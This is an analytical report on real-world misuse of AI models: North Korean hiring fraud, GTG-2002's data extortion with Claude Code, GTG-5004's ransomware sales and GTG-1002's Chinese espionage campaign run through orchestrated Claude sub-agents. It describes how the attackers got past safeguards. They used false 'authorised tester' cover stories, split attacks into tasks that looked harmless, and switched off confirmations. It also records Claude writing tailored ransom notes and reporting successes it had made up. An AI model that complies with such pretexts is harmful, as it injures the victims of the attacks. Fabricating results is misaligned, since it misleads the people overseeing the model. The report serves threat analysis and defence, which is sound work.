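The later reports show the same pattern. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) describes workers using AI to get hired, stay hired and misuse their access, while people controlled the aims and the important decisions. In June, the security company Nisos infiltrated a group that depended on AI for its interviews and on a laptop farm in the United States, as Mascellino reported in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (2026).

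### Whether the workers could do the job unaided

Anthropic reported that these workers did not appear able to write code, debug it or communicate professionally without Claude, yet they passed technical interviews and satisfied their employers. North Korea had historically recruited such workers young and trained them for years at its best universities, which limited how many it could send. Anthropic concluded that AI had removed this limit.

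The report's evidence is the kind of help the users wanted. They needed step-by-step guidance to build basic parts of a web page. In its examples, which simulate real requests, users ask how to use Outlook, how to check whether a programming language is installed, and what a colleague means by the first picnic of the season.

Two months earlier Microsoft had called the workers "highly skilled" and said that some victims counted them among their most talented employees. KnowBe4 (2024) called its own impostor skillful. Lockheed Martin's *Beware of Imposters* (2024), which relays an FBI bulletin, also referred to thousands of highly skilled workers. Its wording is so close to Microsoft's that both may come from the same government description. If so, they are one piece of evidence. The employers' praise is separate evidence, though Microsoft doesn't say how many employers gave it or when.

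Okta's view is closer to Anthropic's. In April 2025 it described the people whom facilitators were helping as "minimally skilled". In a later Okta study, *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, Conant and Tilley (2025) observed that the workers had historically shown less technical sophistication than North Korea's spies and ransomware crews. A person could be less sophisticated than those groups and still be a competent web developer.

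Microsoft's and Anthropic's descriptions could both be accurate if they concern different people. Microsoft described a workforce it had watched since 2020, while Anthropic described the workers who used Claude, who would tend to be the ones who needed help. A skilled worker might use it rarely, or only for tasks that reveal nothing about his ability. Anthropic also took the claim that the workers held jobs at Fortune 500 companies from public reporting, so the users struggling with Outlook in its records may not be the employees who impressed their managers.

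Requests for help are also weak evidence that someone can't program. Many competent programmers now ask a model for code they could write themselves, because it's quicker. The questions about Outlook and picnics are more revealing, but they show unfamiliarity with office life abroad rather than an inability to program.

The best way to settle whether these workers depend on language models would be to match Claude accounts to particular employees. Anthropic knows when it banned each account, and the employer has a dated record of the code that each worker submitted. If a worker's output collapsed on the day of the ban, he depended on the model. Continued output would prove less, because he could have switched to another chatbot within the hour. It would also help to compare his code with work he did before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and to give a supervised programming test to any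 worker who defects or is arrested.

According to GitLab's records, the Beijing group earned more in the first half of 2022 than in any later period, so at least some workers could sell software before they had a chatbot to write it. This rules out the claim that all of the workers depend on language models, but the records don't show whether North Korea has since added less capable people.

The answer also matters for threat models. Anthropic's explanation is that the workers were novices and Claude gave them skills they lacked. If Microsoft is right that they instead lacked time or fluent English, a developer that tested only how much its model helps beginners would have missed the effect.

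### How much money the scheme makes

Anthropic, citing FBI assessments, put the scheme's revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Conant and Tilley wrote that it had earned "tens of millions" for the regime, without specifying a period. In October 2026, The Korea Daily's *North Korean Laptop Farm* (2026) gave a figure of $800 million in its headline about a set of raids in Texas. The charges announced with the raids involved far less money, so the $800 million presumably refers to the programme as a whole.

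The amounts in court cases are much smaller. An indictment in January 2025 accused two North Koreans and three facilitators of placing workers at at least 64 companies from 2018 to 2024, and counted the revenue from ten of them. That June the Justice Department announced actions in 16 states, in which officers seized about 200 computers and 29 financial accounts. One case involved the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans, according to Asia News Network's *North Korean IT workers fraudulently landed jobs at over 100 American firms*. In November the Justice Department announced guilty pleas from four Americans and a Ukrainian who sold identities. NE Herald's *North Korea's high-tech crime ring busted* gives the totals for their scheme.

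Greig (2026) reported the newest case in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*. In September 2026, officers raided more than 40 homes in Texas and took 187 laptops and other devices. Prosecutors also charged two Americans with helping a group of North Koreans earn money from companies in 17 states, but did not say whether those charges were connected to the raids.

| Case | Companies | Amount | Average per company |
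|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 indictment | 10 of at least 64 | $866,255 in revenue | About $87,000 |
| June 2025 case | Over 100 | At least $3 million in costs to the companies | About $30,000 |
| November 2025 guilty pleas | Over 136 | Over $2.2 million in revenue | About $16,000 |
| October 2026 indictment | About 70 | Over $3 million in revenue | About $43,000 |

In these cases, prosecutors have documented about $6 million in revenue over several years, or less if the cases overlap. Court cases cover only the facilitators whom the police catch, so the FBI could still be right. But the large totals rest on government assessments whose methods are not public.

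GitLab's records allow a rough check of these estimates. The Beijing group took in $1.64 million between the start of 2022 and the autumn of 2025, or about $14,000 per member each quarter ($56,000 a year). At that rate, 5,000 workers would bring in $280 million a year, so the FBI's estimate is plausible if the workforce is that large. A total of $800 million would require more than 14,000 workers. However, the group's members were freelancers, and a worker with one or two full-time American engineering salaries would earn much more.

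### How much of it is due to AI

The scheme's total revenue is a poor measure of how much the models helped, since the workers were earning money before they had access to them. Anthropic argued that each worker could now probably hold several jobs at once, which would have been impossible before. This is an inference about what AI makes possible, as the report doesn't count jobs per worker.

In Okta's interview data, Conant and Tilley followed just over 130 identities used in the scheme through more than 6,500 first interviews at over 5,000 companies, up to the middle of 2025. Each identity averaged about 50 interviews. Half of the companies were outside the technology industry, and 27% were outside the United States. At most 10% of the candidates reached a further interview. Conant and Tilley had less confidence in their data after that point, and they withheld details of their methods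 to avoid alerting the workers.

AI could explain much of this volume of applications. Tailoring a cover letter to every job advertisement takes a person hours, and Microsoft has seen the workers' résumés become more polished and lose their grammatical errors. But Conant and Tilley did not compare workers who used AI with workers who didn't, and persistence and stolen identity documents can also produce many applications. GitLab found one man who ran at least 21 identities between 2021 and 2025, using Photoshop to edit his own face into American documents.

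The Beijing group's earnings are the closest available before-and-after comparison, and they fell. Its worst quarter was in the summer of 2025, at just over $11,000 per member, even though models were far better at programming than in 2022. GitLab suggests that employers had become more wary. AI may also have lowered what clients will pay a freelancer for a simple website. The group might have earned even less without AI, and this is only one group of eight people.

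Other evidence also points to a modest effect so far. In March 2026, Microsoft called AI a force multiplier, meaning that it speeds up work that people still direct. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) distinguished the activity the company was seeing from criminals "building new workflows around AI", though its examples were hackers and a scam network rather than remote workers.

AI has clearly made the applications better and the daily work easier, but nobody has shown that it has raised the scheme's total revenue. Because the scheme is large, even a modest effect could be worth a lot. If the workers earn $300 million a year and would have earned a tenth less without AI, then AI is worth $30 million a year to North Korea, several times what prosecutors documented in the four cases above.

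### Harmless requests, small losses and a large total

Microsoft reported in March 2026 that the North Korean workers used AI much as other employees do, and that only their intent differed. Their requests therefore gave a model little reason to refuse. A model that refused such requests would also have to refuse them from millions of honest programmers.

A filter would not work much better. Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask a model for programming help is a North Korean worker, and a filter classifies both workers and honest users correctly 99% of the time. Out of a million users, it would flag all or nearly all of the ten workers, along with about 10,000 innocent people. Even 99% is optimistic, because workers and honest users make such similar requests.

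A few requests did reveal the deception. OpenAI saw users ask for excuses for logging in from unauthorised countries and for ways to make a company laptop appear to be in the United States. OpenAI also noted that the workers had exposed their whole operation to its investigators by using ChatGPT at every step. The assumption that abuse is visible in the request therefore holds for parts of the deception, but not for the workers' daily work.

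The rest of the evidence comes from outside the conversation. Anthropic found the accounts through public reports about the scheme and then through information that others shared privately. It later improved its tools for matching known traces of such groups with activity on Claude. In an April 2026 report, Microsoft described the same problem on the websites where companies advertise jobs. A single visit by a worker looks like any other applicant's, but Microsoft noticed several accounts repeating the same steps from internet addresses it already associated with the scheme. After a worker was hired, someone would sign in from those addresses to set up the worker's pay. Employers also saw a spike in alerts about new hires who appeared to log in from places too far apart to travel between in the time between logins.

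The harm was also hard to see in any single placement. A company that paid a worker $43,000 usually received some software in return, though it might later spend money on lawyers and on cleaning its network. At $43,000 each, it would take about 23,000 placements to reach $1 billion, the lower of OpenAI's two financial thresholds, and that threshold applies only to a single incident. If the FBI's estimate is right, the scheme as a whole could still pass $1 billion in a few years. Developers had mostly left fraud to their usage policies, which set no cumulative loss that would trigger stronger safeguards.

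Wages are a poor measure of the damage. The US government objects mainly because the money pays for nuclear weapons and missiles, in breach of sanctions, and the harm from those weapons may far exceed the amount spent on them. Some workers have also stolen data or extorted their employers. The team behind the 135 invented people copied at least 48 private codebases while working on them, and the man with 21 identities had personnel files on almost 8,000 employees of an American hotel and leisure company. Conant and Tilley expect more of this, because greater scrutiny makes wages harder to earn and gives North Korea's hackers a reason to use the jobs for access to employers' systems.

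The case also counts against the idea that states would gain little from a model's advice. North Korea lacked people who could write good English and deliver routine code. A chatbot and a person willing to copy out its answers were enough to make up for this, without an agent.

### The accounts banned before their first prompt

Anthropic had more success against another North Korean operation, known as Contagious Interview, whose members pose as employers instead of job applicants. They offer programmers jobs, ask them to complete a technical test, and hide malware in the test files.

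On 22 October 2024 the group opened four Claude accounts. Anthropic's automated systems banned two of them immediately, and the group abandoned the others without sending a prompt. The accounts had used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already tied to North Korea, so Anthropic could stop the group based on its identity rather than its prompts. The same kind of information later led Anthropic to the remote workers, but by then they had probably done months of work with Claude, judging by the share of their use that was consistent with employment.

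The ban kept this group off Claude at the time, but it did not end the campaign. Anthropic cites more than 140 victims, and the group later developed new malware. In 2025 GitLab banned 131 accounts for distributing North Korean malware. That September, GitLab watched one of the campaign's developers use ChatGPT and the coding tool Cursor to better disguise a malicious program. He got help by lying about his purpose. GitLab has not seen the finished version in use.

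The two schemes also share people. In July 2025 GitLab found the notes of a man who distributed the malware and had more than 1,000 targets on his list. He recorded that 209 had replied and 88 had run the malicious files. The notes also included code and documents for contract programming work, and GitLab thinks he was probably doing both jobs at once.

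## Data extortion and ransomware by criminals using Claude, 2025

In mid-2025, a criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, to break into the computer networks of at least 17 organisations, copy their files and write extortion threats. He demanded between $75,000 and about $500,000 to keep their data secret. Anthropic's August report also described GTG-5004, who used Claude to write ransomware and sold it to other criminals.

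Anthropic concluded from both cases that AI is lowering the barrier to serious cybercrime. This fits the ransomware seller well, but the extortionist was probably already a competent hacker, and he used Claude mainly for work that would otherwise have required other people.

### One operator and at least 17 organisations

Anthropic has not named the victims, which included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions, a defence contractor and a financial institution. According to Gizmodo's *Chatbot’s Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers*, Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the campaign appeared to come from one hacker outside the United States. OODA Loop's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat* calls the culprit a "cybercrime ring", but also quotes Klein on what a single individual can now do.

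The figure of 17 is uncertain. Anthropic wrote in its full report that the operation had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in the previous month, but its shorter summary said the attacker had targeted them. The company could see what he asked Claude to do, but not necessarily whether a ransom note arrived or how the victim responded. Gizmodo reported that the operation lasted over three months. He was targeting a new organisation about every two days if Anthropic counted only the last month, or about every five days if the 17 attacks were spread over three months.

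When the report came out, it was unclear how many victims had paid or how much he had made. More than a year later, it seems that no victim has come forward publicly and no police force has announced an arrest. Almost everything known about the case therefore comes from Anthropic. The sample documents in its report are simulations that Anthropic wrote based on the real ones, so they show the kind of material Claude produced but not its exact wording.

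### The five phases

Before attacking anyone, the man wrote a file of standing instructions for Claude Code, which consults such a file throughout its work. Programmers normally use it to explain how they like things done. His file falsely described him as an authorised security tester and set out his preferred methods of attack, rules for choosing targets and a checklist for each new network. It let him repeat the same procedure on each victim. Anthropic describes the file as a guide to his preferences and reports that Claude still made both tactical and strategic decisions.

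In the first phase, reconnaissance, Claude scanned thousands of the gateways that employees use to log in to their organisations' networks remotely. It wrote the scanning programs and sorted the results by country and type of technology. The man chose his victims largely from these results, which may explain why they included both religious institutions and a defence contractor. One of the simulated summaries lists several businesses that he had dropped to concentrate on a government financial institution.

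In the second phase, the break-in, Claude searched each network for its most important machines and extracted passwords that gave access to others. Anthropic's account is less clear here about who was in control. The company describes Claude as extracting the passwords itself, but sums up its role as support and guidance during live intrusions. Klein went further, according to OODA Loop, and said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In another simulated summary, the man supplies the access details and has switched off Claude Code's usual confirmations. He seems to have decided where to start and then let the agent continue without approving each step.

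Claude next altered an existing program so that antivirus software would not recognise it, then wrote a replacement from scratch. When the first disguises failed, it supplied others. The man asked for the programs to look like ordinary Microsoft software.

In the fourth phase Claude copied Social Security numbers, bank details, patients' records and defence documents subject to American export controls, and sorted thousands of personal records by how the man might profit from them. He had set the goal of making money, and according to Anthropic, Claude decided which data to take.

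In the last phase, extortion, Claude suggested how much to demand and wrote ransom notes that cited the victim's finances and number of employees. The notes, which appeared on the victim's screens when the computers started up, set a deadline of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that rose after it. Anthropic does not say how often the man changed Claude's proposed amounts or whether he edited the notes.

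### Reading the accounts to set the price

Claude's work on the stolen files was more unusual than its hacking. It read the victims' financial records and worked out a sum they might plausibly pay, which helps an extortionist avoid asking for too little, or for so much that the victim may pay nothing.

Claude also suggested other ways to profit. One simulated "profit plan" targeting an organisation that depends on donations gave the criminal four options. He could threaten to publish its salaries and sell its donor list, sell the data to other criminals instead, or blackmail the largest donors individually. The fourth option was to start with the organisation and move on to the other options if it refused. The plan also estimated revenue and the chance of success.

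The simulated note to a defence contractor uses different threats to match what such a company fears. It names specific contracts and warns that export-control agencies, competitors and newspapers will receive the files. It then presents a six-figure demand as a small part of what the company would lose if they did.

Experienced criminals already did most of this themselves. *LLMs & Ransomware*, a late-2025 analysis by SentinelLABS, a security company's research arm, concludes that a typical well-resourced ransomware group could have carried out every step of the operation. This operation took far fewer people. GTG-2002 was also not alone in automating the negotiation. In mid-2025 the ransomware business Global Group advertised an AI chat feature that, it claimed, would study a victim's revenue and tailor messages accordingly.

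Much of the work that AI saves criminals is reading what they have stolen. A stolen archive may hold hundreds of gigabytes, often in a language the thief doesn't know. SentinelLABS gives the example of a Russian speaker who overlooks a file because its name is the Turkish or German word for "invoice". GTG-2002 worked with Claude in Russian, but SentinelLABS thinks his notes were probably in English, since ransomware criminals usually avoid victims in Russia and neighbouring states.

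Saving labour also changes which victims are worth attacking. Suppose each member of a five-person gang wants $50,000 from an attack. The gang needs a victim who will pay $250,000, while a lone criminal with an AI agent needs one who will pay only $50,000, and there are many more of those. GTG-2002's lowest demand, $75,000, would have given each member of such a gang only $15,000.

Anthropic's August report also describes a campaign in which attackers used Claude in the older way, as an assistant. A Chinese group spent nine months attacking Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases, with Claude as technical adviser and programmer in almost every part of the campaign. GTG-2002 had handed over more of the work to Claude, and the espionage campaign that began in September handed over even more.

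In August 2025, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) presented what they called the first threat model of ransomware run by a language model, along with a working prototype, in *Ransomware 3.0*. Their program contains only plain English instructions, and a model writes the malicious code during the attack. The model also plans and carries out the whole attack, which makes the system more autonomous than GTG-2002's. By the time the threat model appeared, GTG-2002 had already carried out a cruder version, in which a human directed the attack and no data was encrypted.

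### "Vibe hacking" and the question of skill

Anthropic titled its account of GTG-2002 "Vibe hacking", a term it credits to security researchers. The phrase is a play on "vibe coding", which the programmer Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), vibe coding means building software by telling a model what you want and trying out the result, without looking at the code. People who can't program can work this way.

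Anthropic called the man a sophisticated cybercriminal in its report's summary, although the name suggests an amateur. It also called the operation sophisticated, and it reserved the phrase "only basic coding skills" for the ransomware seller. Klein, too, was talking about what a "sophisticated actor" could now do without a team. But parts of the report also suggest an amateur, such as the statement that a model can now provide "instant expertise".

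Anthropic's simulated version of the instruction file supports Klein's description, because a beginner would not know to ask for most of what it contains. It covers how to map a network, collect passwords, gain wider access and stay hidden, and it sets out a seven-step routine for each new network.

The file is not conclusive, though. He could have copied it from a criminal forum or had Claude write it. In one simulated summary, he asks Claude to repair his hacking tools, but both a beginner and an expert in a hurry would need that help. His actual conversations would be better evidence of whether he understood the work well enough to notice Claude's mistakes and tell it what to try instead, or relied on Claude's expertise and only pasted in error messages and asked it to carry on.

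The GTG-2002 hacker was probably skilled, judging by the published evidence. "Low-skill" is therefore a poor label for the case, and it may lead developers to test only how much a model helps beginners. To measure how much Claude helped him, they would have to give an experienced hacker an agent and count how many networks he could handle in a week.

### The ransomware seller

GTG-5004, based in Britain, is a better example of a criminal who lacked skill. He charged $400 for a ransomware program, $800 for a full kit with a control panel for managing victims, and $1,200 for a tool that hid other programs from antivirus software. He posted video demonstrations and said his products were only for education and research.

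Anthropic judged that he depended on Claude to write and repair the ransomware, which improved as he kept prompting. Early versions had basic encryption and some ability to avoid detection. Later versions resisted analysis and deleted backup copies that victims might have used to recover their files. The latest had better methods of delivery and remote control.

The evidence that GTG-5004 lacked skill is the help he asked Claude for, as it was with the North Korean workers. But relying on Claude doesn't prove a lack of skill. Another developer in the same report, a Russian speaker, relied heavily on Claude to write malware, yet knew well how Windows works internally. Copies of his programs appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing them. Anthropic thought that he understood his code and GTG-5004 did not, presumably because of how they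 talked about it, though it hedged its judgement of GTG-5004 with "appear" and "seemingly".

If Anthropic is right, GTG-2002 gained labour from Claude, while GTG-5004 gained knowledge. GTG-2002 attacked organisations himself and had Claude work on their networks, whereas Claude's part in GTG-5004's scheme was over before his customers attacked anyone.

Using Claude to develop malware, as he did, is much more common than using it for lateral movement inside a network, as GTG-2002 did. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The users of 560 accounts had Claude help develop malware, but only 54 used it for lateral movement. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, against 46.8 for the whole group. The attackers' technical skill was only weakly correlated (0.28) with the rest of the score. Guru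 and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the proportions may not hold for everyone who misuses Claude.

The harm GTG-5004 did is hard to estimate. Anthropic reported that he sold his packages to other criminals, but it did not say how many, and it identified no victims. His customers may also have gained little, because criminals could already buy or rent ransomware elsewhere. Claude could have helped the seller enormously while barely changing the number of attacks. To find out, investigators would have to trace his program in real incidents and determine what the buyers would have used instead.

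### How the sums compare with the harm thresholds

Even on generous assumptions, GTG-2002's demands totalled far less than the harm thresholds that developers had set. The total would have been $8.5 million if all 17 organisations had received a demand of $500,000, and about $1.3 million if all had received the lowest demand. The true total was probably below $8.5 million, since most victims would not have received the largest demand, but it could be slightly higher because Anthropic reported that a few demands exceeded $500,000.

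Two gangs with no reported link to this case show how large extortion can become. Scattered Spider carried out at least 120 attacks and received more than $115 million in ransoms, according to a US Justice Department official quoted in Fortune (2025). The 8-Digits Team, which targeted hospitals and schools, demanded more than $500 million in ransoms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Alleged Member of "8-Digits Team" Ransomware Group Extradited from Italy* (2026). Its members boasted of holding over 70 million health records.

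| Sum | Amount | Compared with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, 17 demands of $75,000 | $1.3 million | 0.13% |
| GTG-2002, 17 demands of $500,000 | $8.5 million | 0.85% |
| Scattered Spider, ransoms paid | Over $115 million | Over 11% |
| 8-Digits Team, ransoms demanded | Over $500 million | Over 50% |
| OpenAI's framework for its legal duties, losses from one incident | $1 billion | 100% |
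| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, taking "hundreds of billions" as $200 billion | $200 billion | 200 times as much |

At $500,000 a victim and 17 victims a month, GTG-2002 would have needed 2,000 victims and almost ten years to reach $1 billion. Even then he would not have met the standard in OpenAI's legal framework, which applies to a single incident. The same rule would exclude the 8-Digits Team's demands unless its whole campaign counted as one incident. These standards leave out nearly all extortion, with or without AI.

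Ransom demands are a crude measure of harm. They overstate it when victims refuse to pay, and they leave out the cost of lawyers, repairs and warning the people whose records were stolen. If four of the 17 organisations paid $300,000 each and all 17 spent $1 million on cleaning up, the total loss would be about $18 million, more than twice the highest estimate of the demands. But the conclusion about thresholds is unlikely to change, because the organisations would have to lose an average of about $59 million each for the total to reach $1 billion.

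The gap is less reassuring for harms that can't be measured in money. OpenAI's legal framework also covers any incident that kills more than 50 people, and GTG-2002 had entered the networks of healthcare providers and emergency services. He copied data and left the systems running. Anthropic's simulated report on a break-in at a government institution lists what his access would have allowed, including destroying the backups and encrypting every machine. A criminal who did that to an ambulance service could endanger lives without demanding any more money. A developer deciding how dangerous an agent is should therefore count the harm that GTG-2002's access made possible, as well as the sums in the table, which reflect only what he chose to do.

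### Which assumptions failed

The clearest failure was treating the model mainly as a source of information. Anthropic planned to test its safeguards by checking whether people could extract dangerous information from a model, but GTG-2002 had his own methods and needed the model to carry them out. Not every developer made this assumption. Google's threshold from May 2024 covered automated attacks on weakly defended organisations, and OpenAI had also written about models that carry out attacks. Neither company can be said to have missed this pathway, although GTG-2002's attacks were not fully automated, since he still chose the goal and the methods.

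The GTG-5004 case also shows that investigators can no longer infer a skilled attacker from a complex attack, while GTG-2002 shows that an operation on this scale does not need several people. Anthropic's report combines these points, but the distinction matters because training a model to withhold dangerous knowledge would mainly hinder criminals who lack skill, like GTG-5004. In September 2026, after seeing extortion crews and other groups use Claude in similar ways, Anthropic wrote that an attack's sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind it.

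Developers who expected only novel techniques to be dangerous would have overlooked both criminals. GTG-2002 found organisations with known weaknesses, took passwords and copied files, and Anthropic did not report that he used any previously unknown flaw. GTG-5004's ransomware also used established methods. No one has reported that GTG-2002 destroyed anything, while Anthropic's stated concern at the time was "sophisticated destructive" attacks.

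The assumption that abuse is visible in a user's requests held much better here than it had with the North Korean workers. A cover story about authorised testing can explain a request to break into a network, but it does not explain well a ransom note with a demand based on the victim's accounts, or a plan to blackmail donors. Claude wrote both anyway. GTG-5004 also asked for working ransomware over months. In both cases the requests showed signs of abuse that refusals and filters could have caught, but these safeguards did not stop it.

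Anthropic's automated checks do not seem to have caught GTG-2002 either. In its account of the Chinese group, the company says it found both that group and the criminal in its "first case", apparently GTG-2002, through ad hoc threat hunting, in which analysts look for suspicious activity. Afterwards it began building a classifier for this type of operation and added another detection method so that its standard checks would pick up similar behaviour. After the ransomware case, it added ways to detect users uploading, changing or generating malware.

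Neither criminal is known to have caused a very large harm, so the cases did not contradict the assumption that only such harms need thresholds, but they do not show that the assumption was wise. Anthropic handled both cases under its usage policy, which let it act without a capability threshold but also meant that it acted after the harm had begun.

Anthropic could also still ban both men. It banned GTG-2002's accounts as soon as it discovered the operation, but he had already copied data from his victims. Banning GTG-5004 stopped him from improving his ransomware with Claude, but it could not disable the copies he had already sold. SentinelLABS expects the most capable crews to move to models that they run on their own computers, where no provider can monitor or ban them.

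## The September 2025 espionage campaign: how it worked

In mid-September 2025, a few weeks after reporting on GTG-2002, Anthropic detected a spying operation in which Claude Code did even more of the work. The company attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group had built a program that handed small jobs to many copies of Claude and needed a person only to approve the most important steps.

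Several developers had already listed automated attacks among the dangers they were preparing for, so the campaign was less surprising than the remote-worker fraud. But they had thought models were not yet good enough to do serious damage this way.

### The targets and the evidence against China

GTG-1002 targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group breached a handful of them, but did not name any. Press accounts sometimes confuse the number targeted with the number breached. CyberScoop's otherwise careful *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* begins by stating that the group breached at least 30.

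In December 2025, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified to Congress about the campaign. The transcript, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), gives the best account of how the company found the group. One of Anthropic's automated systems raised an alert within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity. Staff then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as they identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. The group may therefore have kept some accounts for more than three weeks.

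Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state was behind the campaign. Graham cited technical evidence from the network that the hackers used to disguise their connections, and targets that matched those of earlier Chinese operations. The hackers also worked Chinese business hours, with lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that they worked from nine to six and took weekends off.

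The working hours are weak evidence, since other people in the same time zone keep the same hours and a careful impostor could copy them. The technical evidence is probably stronger, but Anthropic has not published it, and Klein said there was more that he could not disclose.

### One program and many copies of Claude

The group's main creation was a program that connected Claude Code to hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving models access to other software. An operator entered a target, and the program broke the attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked. Separate instances of Claude, which Anthropic calls sub-agents, then carried out the tasks.

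The program also stored what each instance had found. A language model normally starts a new session without any knowledge of earlier ones, so a person would otherwise have had to keep track of an attack lasting several days. The stored record let Claude resume an attack where it had stopped, and the program could use the result of one task to choose the next. The program kept a separate record for each target and worked on several targets at once.

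Klein told CyberScoop that building this program was the hardest part of the operation and that people had to do it. The group therefore needed capable programmers before Claude attacked anyone. But it had to build the program only once, so the work per target fell as the number of targets grew. If the program took 1,000 hours to build, for example, that would be about 33 hours per target for 30 targets and about 3 hours per target for 300.

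### Six phases and the points of approval

The operators gave Claude a false account in which it was helping with defensive security testing, and the instances that carried out the tasks saw only fragments of the whole operation. Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

| Phase | Claude's part | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing a target | Very little | Chose the target and started the program |
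| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the target's systems and looked for possible weaknesses | Reviewed the findings |
| 3. Breaking in | Found a flaw, prepared and tested a way to exploit it, and used it | **Approved the move from reconnaissance to attack** |
| 4. Passwords and lateral movement | Collected passwords and worked out which systems they opened | **Approved the use of stolen passwords and access to the most sensitive systems** |
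| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | **Approved the final choice of data to take** |
| 6. Keeping records | Wrote up the systems, passwords and data it had found | None |

Anthropic gives rough times for two of these phases. Finding a flaw and using it to get in took Claude one to four hours, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. Stealing the contents of a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. The two reviews add up to at most half an hour, so one person could have handled 16 such attacks in an eight-hour day. The real number was probably lower, because the operators also had to review the stolen passwords, and Claude sometimes reported successes it had made up.

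A person controlled the direction of the attack, but Claude could do considerable damage between approvals. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude logged in with stolen passwords, created a hidden account that the attackers could use to return, then downloaded and sorted the results. The operator reviewed this work and decided which data to take only afterward.

Anthropic's full report lists the three approvals in the table, but its shorter summary estimates "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each hacking campaign. The higher figure may include choosing the target and reviewing the reconnaissance.

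Klein described the operators' part to The Wall Street Journal as a handful of short replies. One of his examples, which Technology Magazine (2026) reprinted, was "Oh, that doesn’ t look right, Claude, are you sure?" An operator has to know what a plausible result looks like to ask that, so the replies could be brief and still require skill. (The magazine also repeats an early claim that Claude handled thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the day after publication to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.)

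Claude's records made it easy for one operator to take over from another. Anthropic also has evidence that the group passed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted. Banning the group's Claude accounts would not have removed those teams from a victim's network. The victim would still have had to find and close the hidden accounts there.

### An earlier campaign with Claude as an assistant

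The Chinese group that attacked Vietnam for nine months had used Claude as an assistant. The group appears to have broken into telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural management systems. Anthropic thinks the group was probably gathering intelligence, and has not connected it with GTG-1002.

Anthropic found that the group used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Each tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. Claude wrote programs to scan Vietnamese internet addresses, interpreted scan results, improved the group's password-cracking methods and helped plan how to move between systems inside a network. The hackers already knew a good deal about Windows, Linux, web applications and databases, so Claude probably saved them time more often than it taught them something new.

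Claude therefore had a part in almost every stage of both campaigns. The main difference between them, which a count of tactics would miss, was whether a person had to relay information between Claude and the target. A hacker who uses Claude as an assistant has to take its answers to the target and bring the results back. If an attack takes 100 steps and each exchange takes five minutes, he spends more than eight hours on the exchanges alone. GTG-1002's program passed the results back to Claude automatically, so the operator had only a few reviews to do.

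Klein told CyberScoop that in March 2025 hackers were still copying and pasting from conversations with the chatbot. After Claude Code came out, they used it to write their programs faster. By September, GTG-1002 had Claude Code carrying out most of an attack.

### Ordinary tools in a new arrangement

GTG-1002 relied mostly on free, open-source tools of the kind professional security testers use, including network scanners and password crackers, and focused its own work on connecting them. Graham testified that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new technique.

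Two other witnesses at the hearing held similar views. Royal Hansen, a vice president at Google, said the attack had in many ways used commodity tools. Michael Coates, an investor who had led security at Mozilla, said it might not have involved any new methods. Both were commenting on Anthropic's account, so their testimony is expert opinion, not independent evidence of what happened.

Claude wrote some code specifically for each target, because an exploit has to fit the system it attacks. Experienced hackers do this routinely, and it is much easier than finding new flaws in well-protected software. OpenAI's Critical threshold describes that harder ability, and Anthropic's policy listed it as a concern.

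A developer could therefore have tested whether its model could develop new exploits, found little, and still missed what the model could do for GTG-1002. As with GTG-2002, the developer would have learned more by counting how many practice networks one operator could break into with the model while spending only a few minutes on each approval.

Such a test would measure labour, which was probably the group's main gain. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. If so, a state with ten suitable operators could run as many attacks as one with about a hundred hackers, without recruiting and training that many people.

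The campaign is evidence against Anthropic's 2023 expectation that states would benefit later than other attackers. Even a well-funded intelligence service is limited by how many hackers it has and how many hours they can work.

### Harmful intent spread over many requests

A security tester and a spy both scan a network, look for flaws and try passwords. The tester has the owner's permission, but a request to scan a server doesn't show whether that permission exists. Anthropic reported that each task GTG-1002 gave Claude's sub-agents looked legitimate on its own. *Magnet* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse across sessions, describes how filters that check one task at a time can miss this kind of attack.

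At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that requests for help finding vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. They could be, but most of the flags would be false alarms, as they would be with a filter for North Korean workers. Refusing all these requests would also harm defenders. Hansen told the House Committee on Homeland Security that defenders should use AI to find the same vulnerabilities that attackers find, and patch them.

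A developer can learn more by reviewing all of a customer's activity, but GTG-1002 made this difficult too. Graham testified that the group used many accounts, with separate instances of Claude handling parts of the attacks on different targets. An investigator looking at one account might have seen what looked like a tester working for a single client. The investigator would have had to connect the accounts to see that the same people were testing about 30 unrelated companies and government agencies, which no ordinary testing firm would do in secret.

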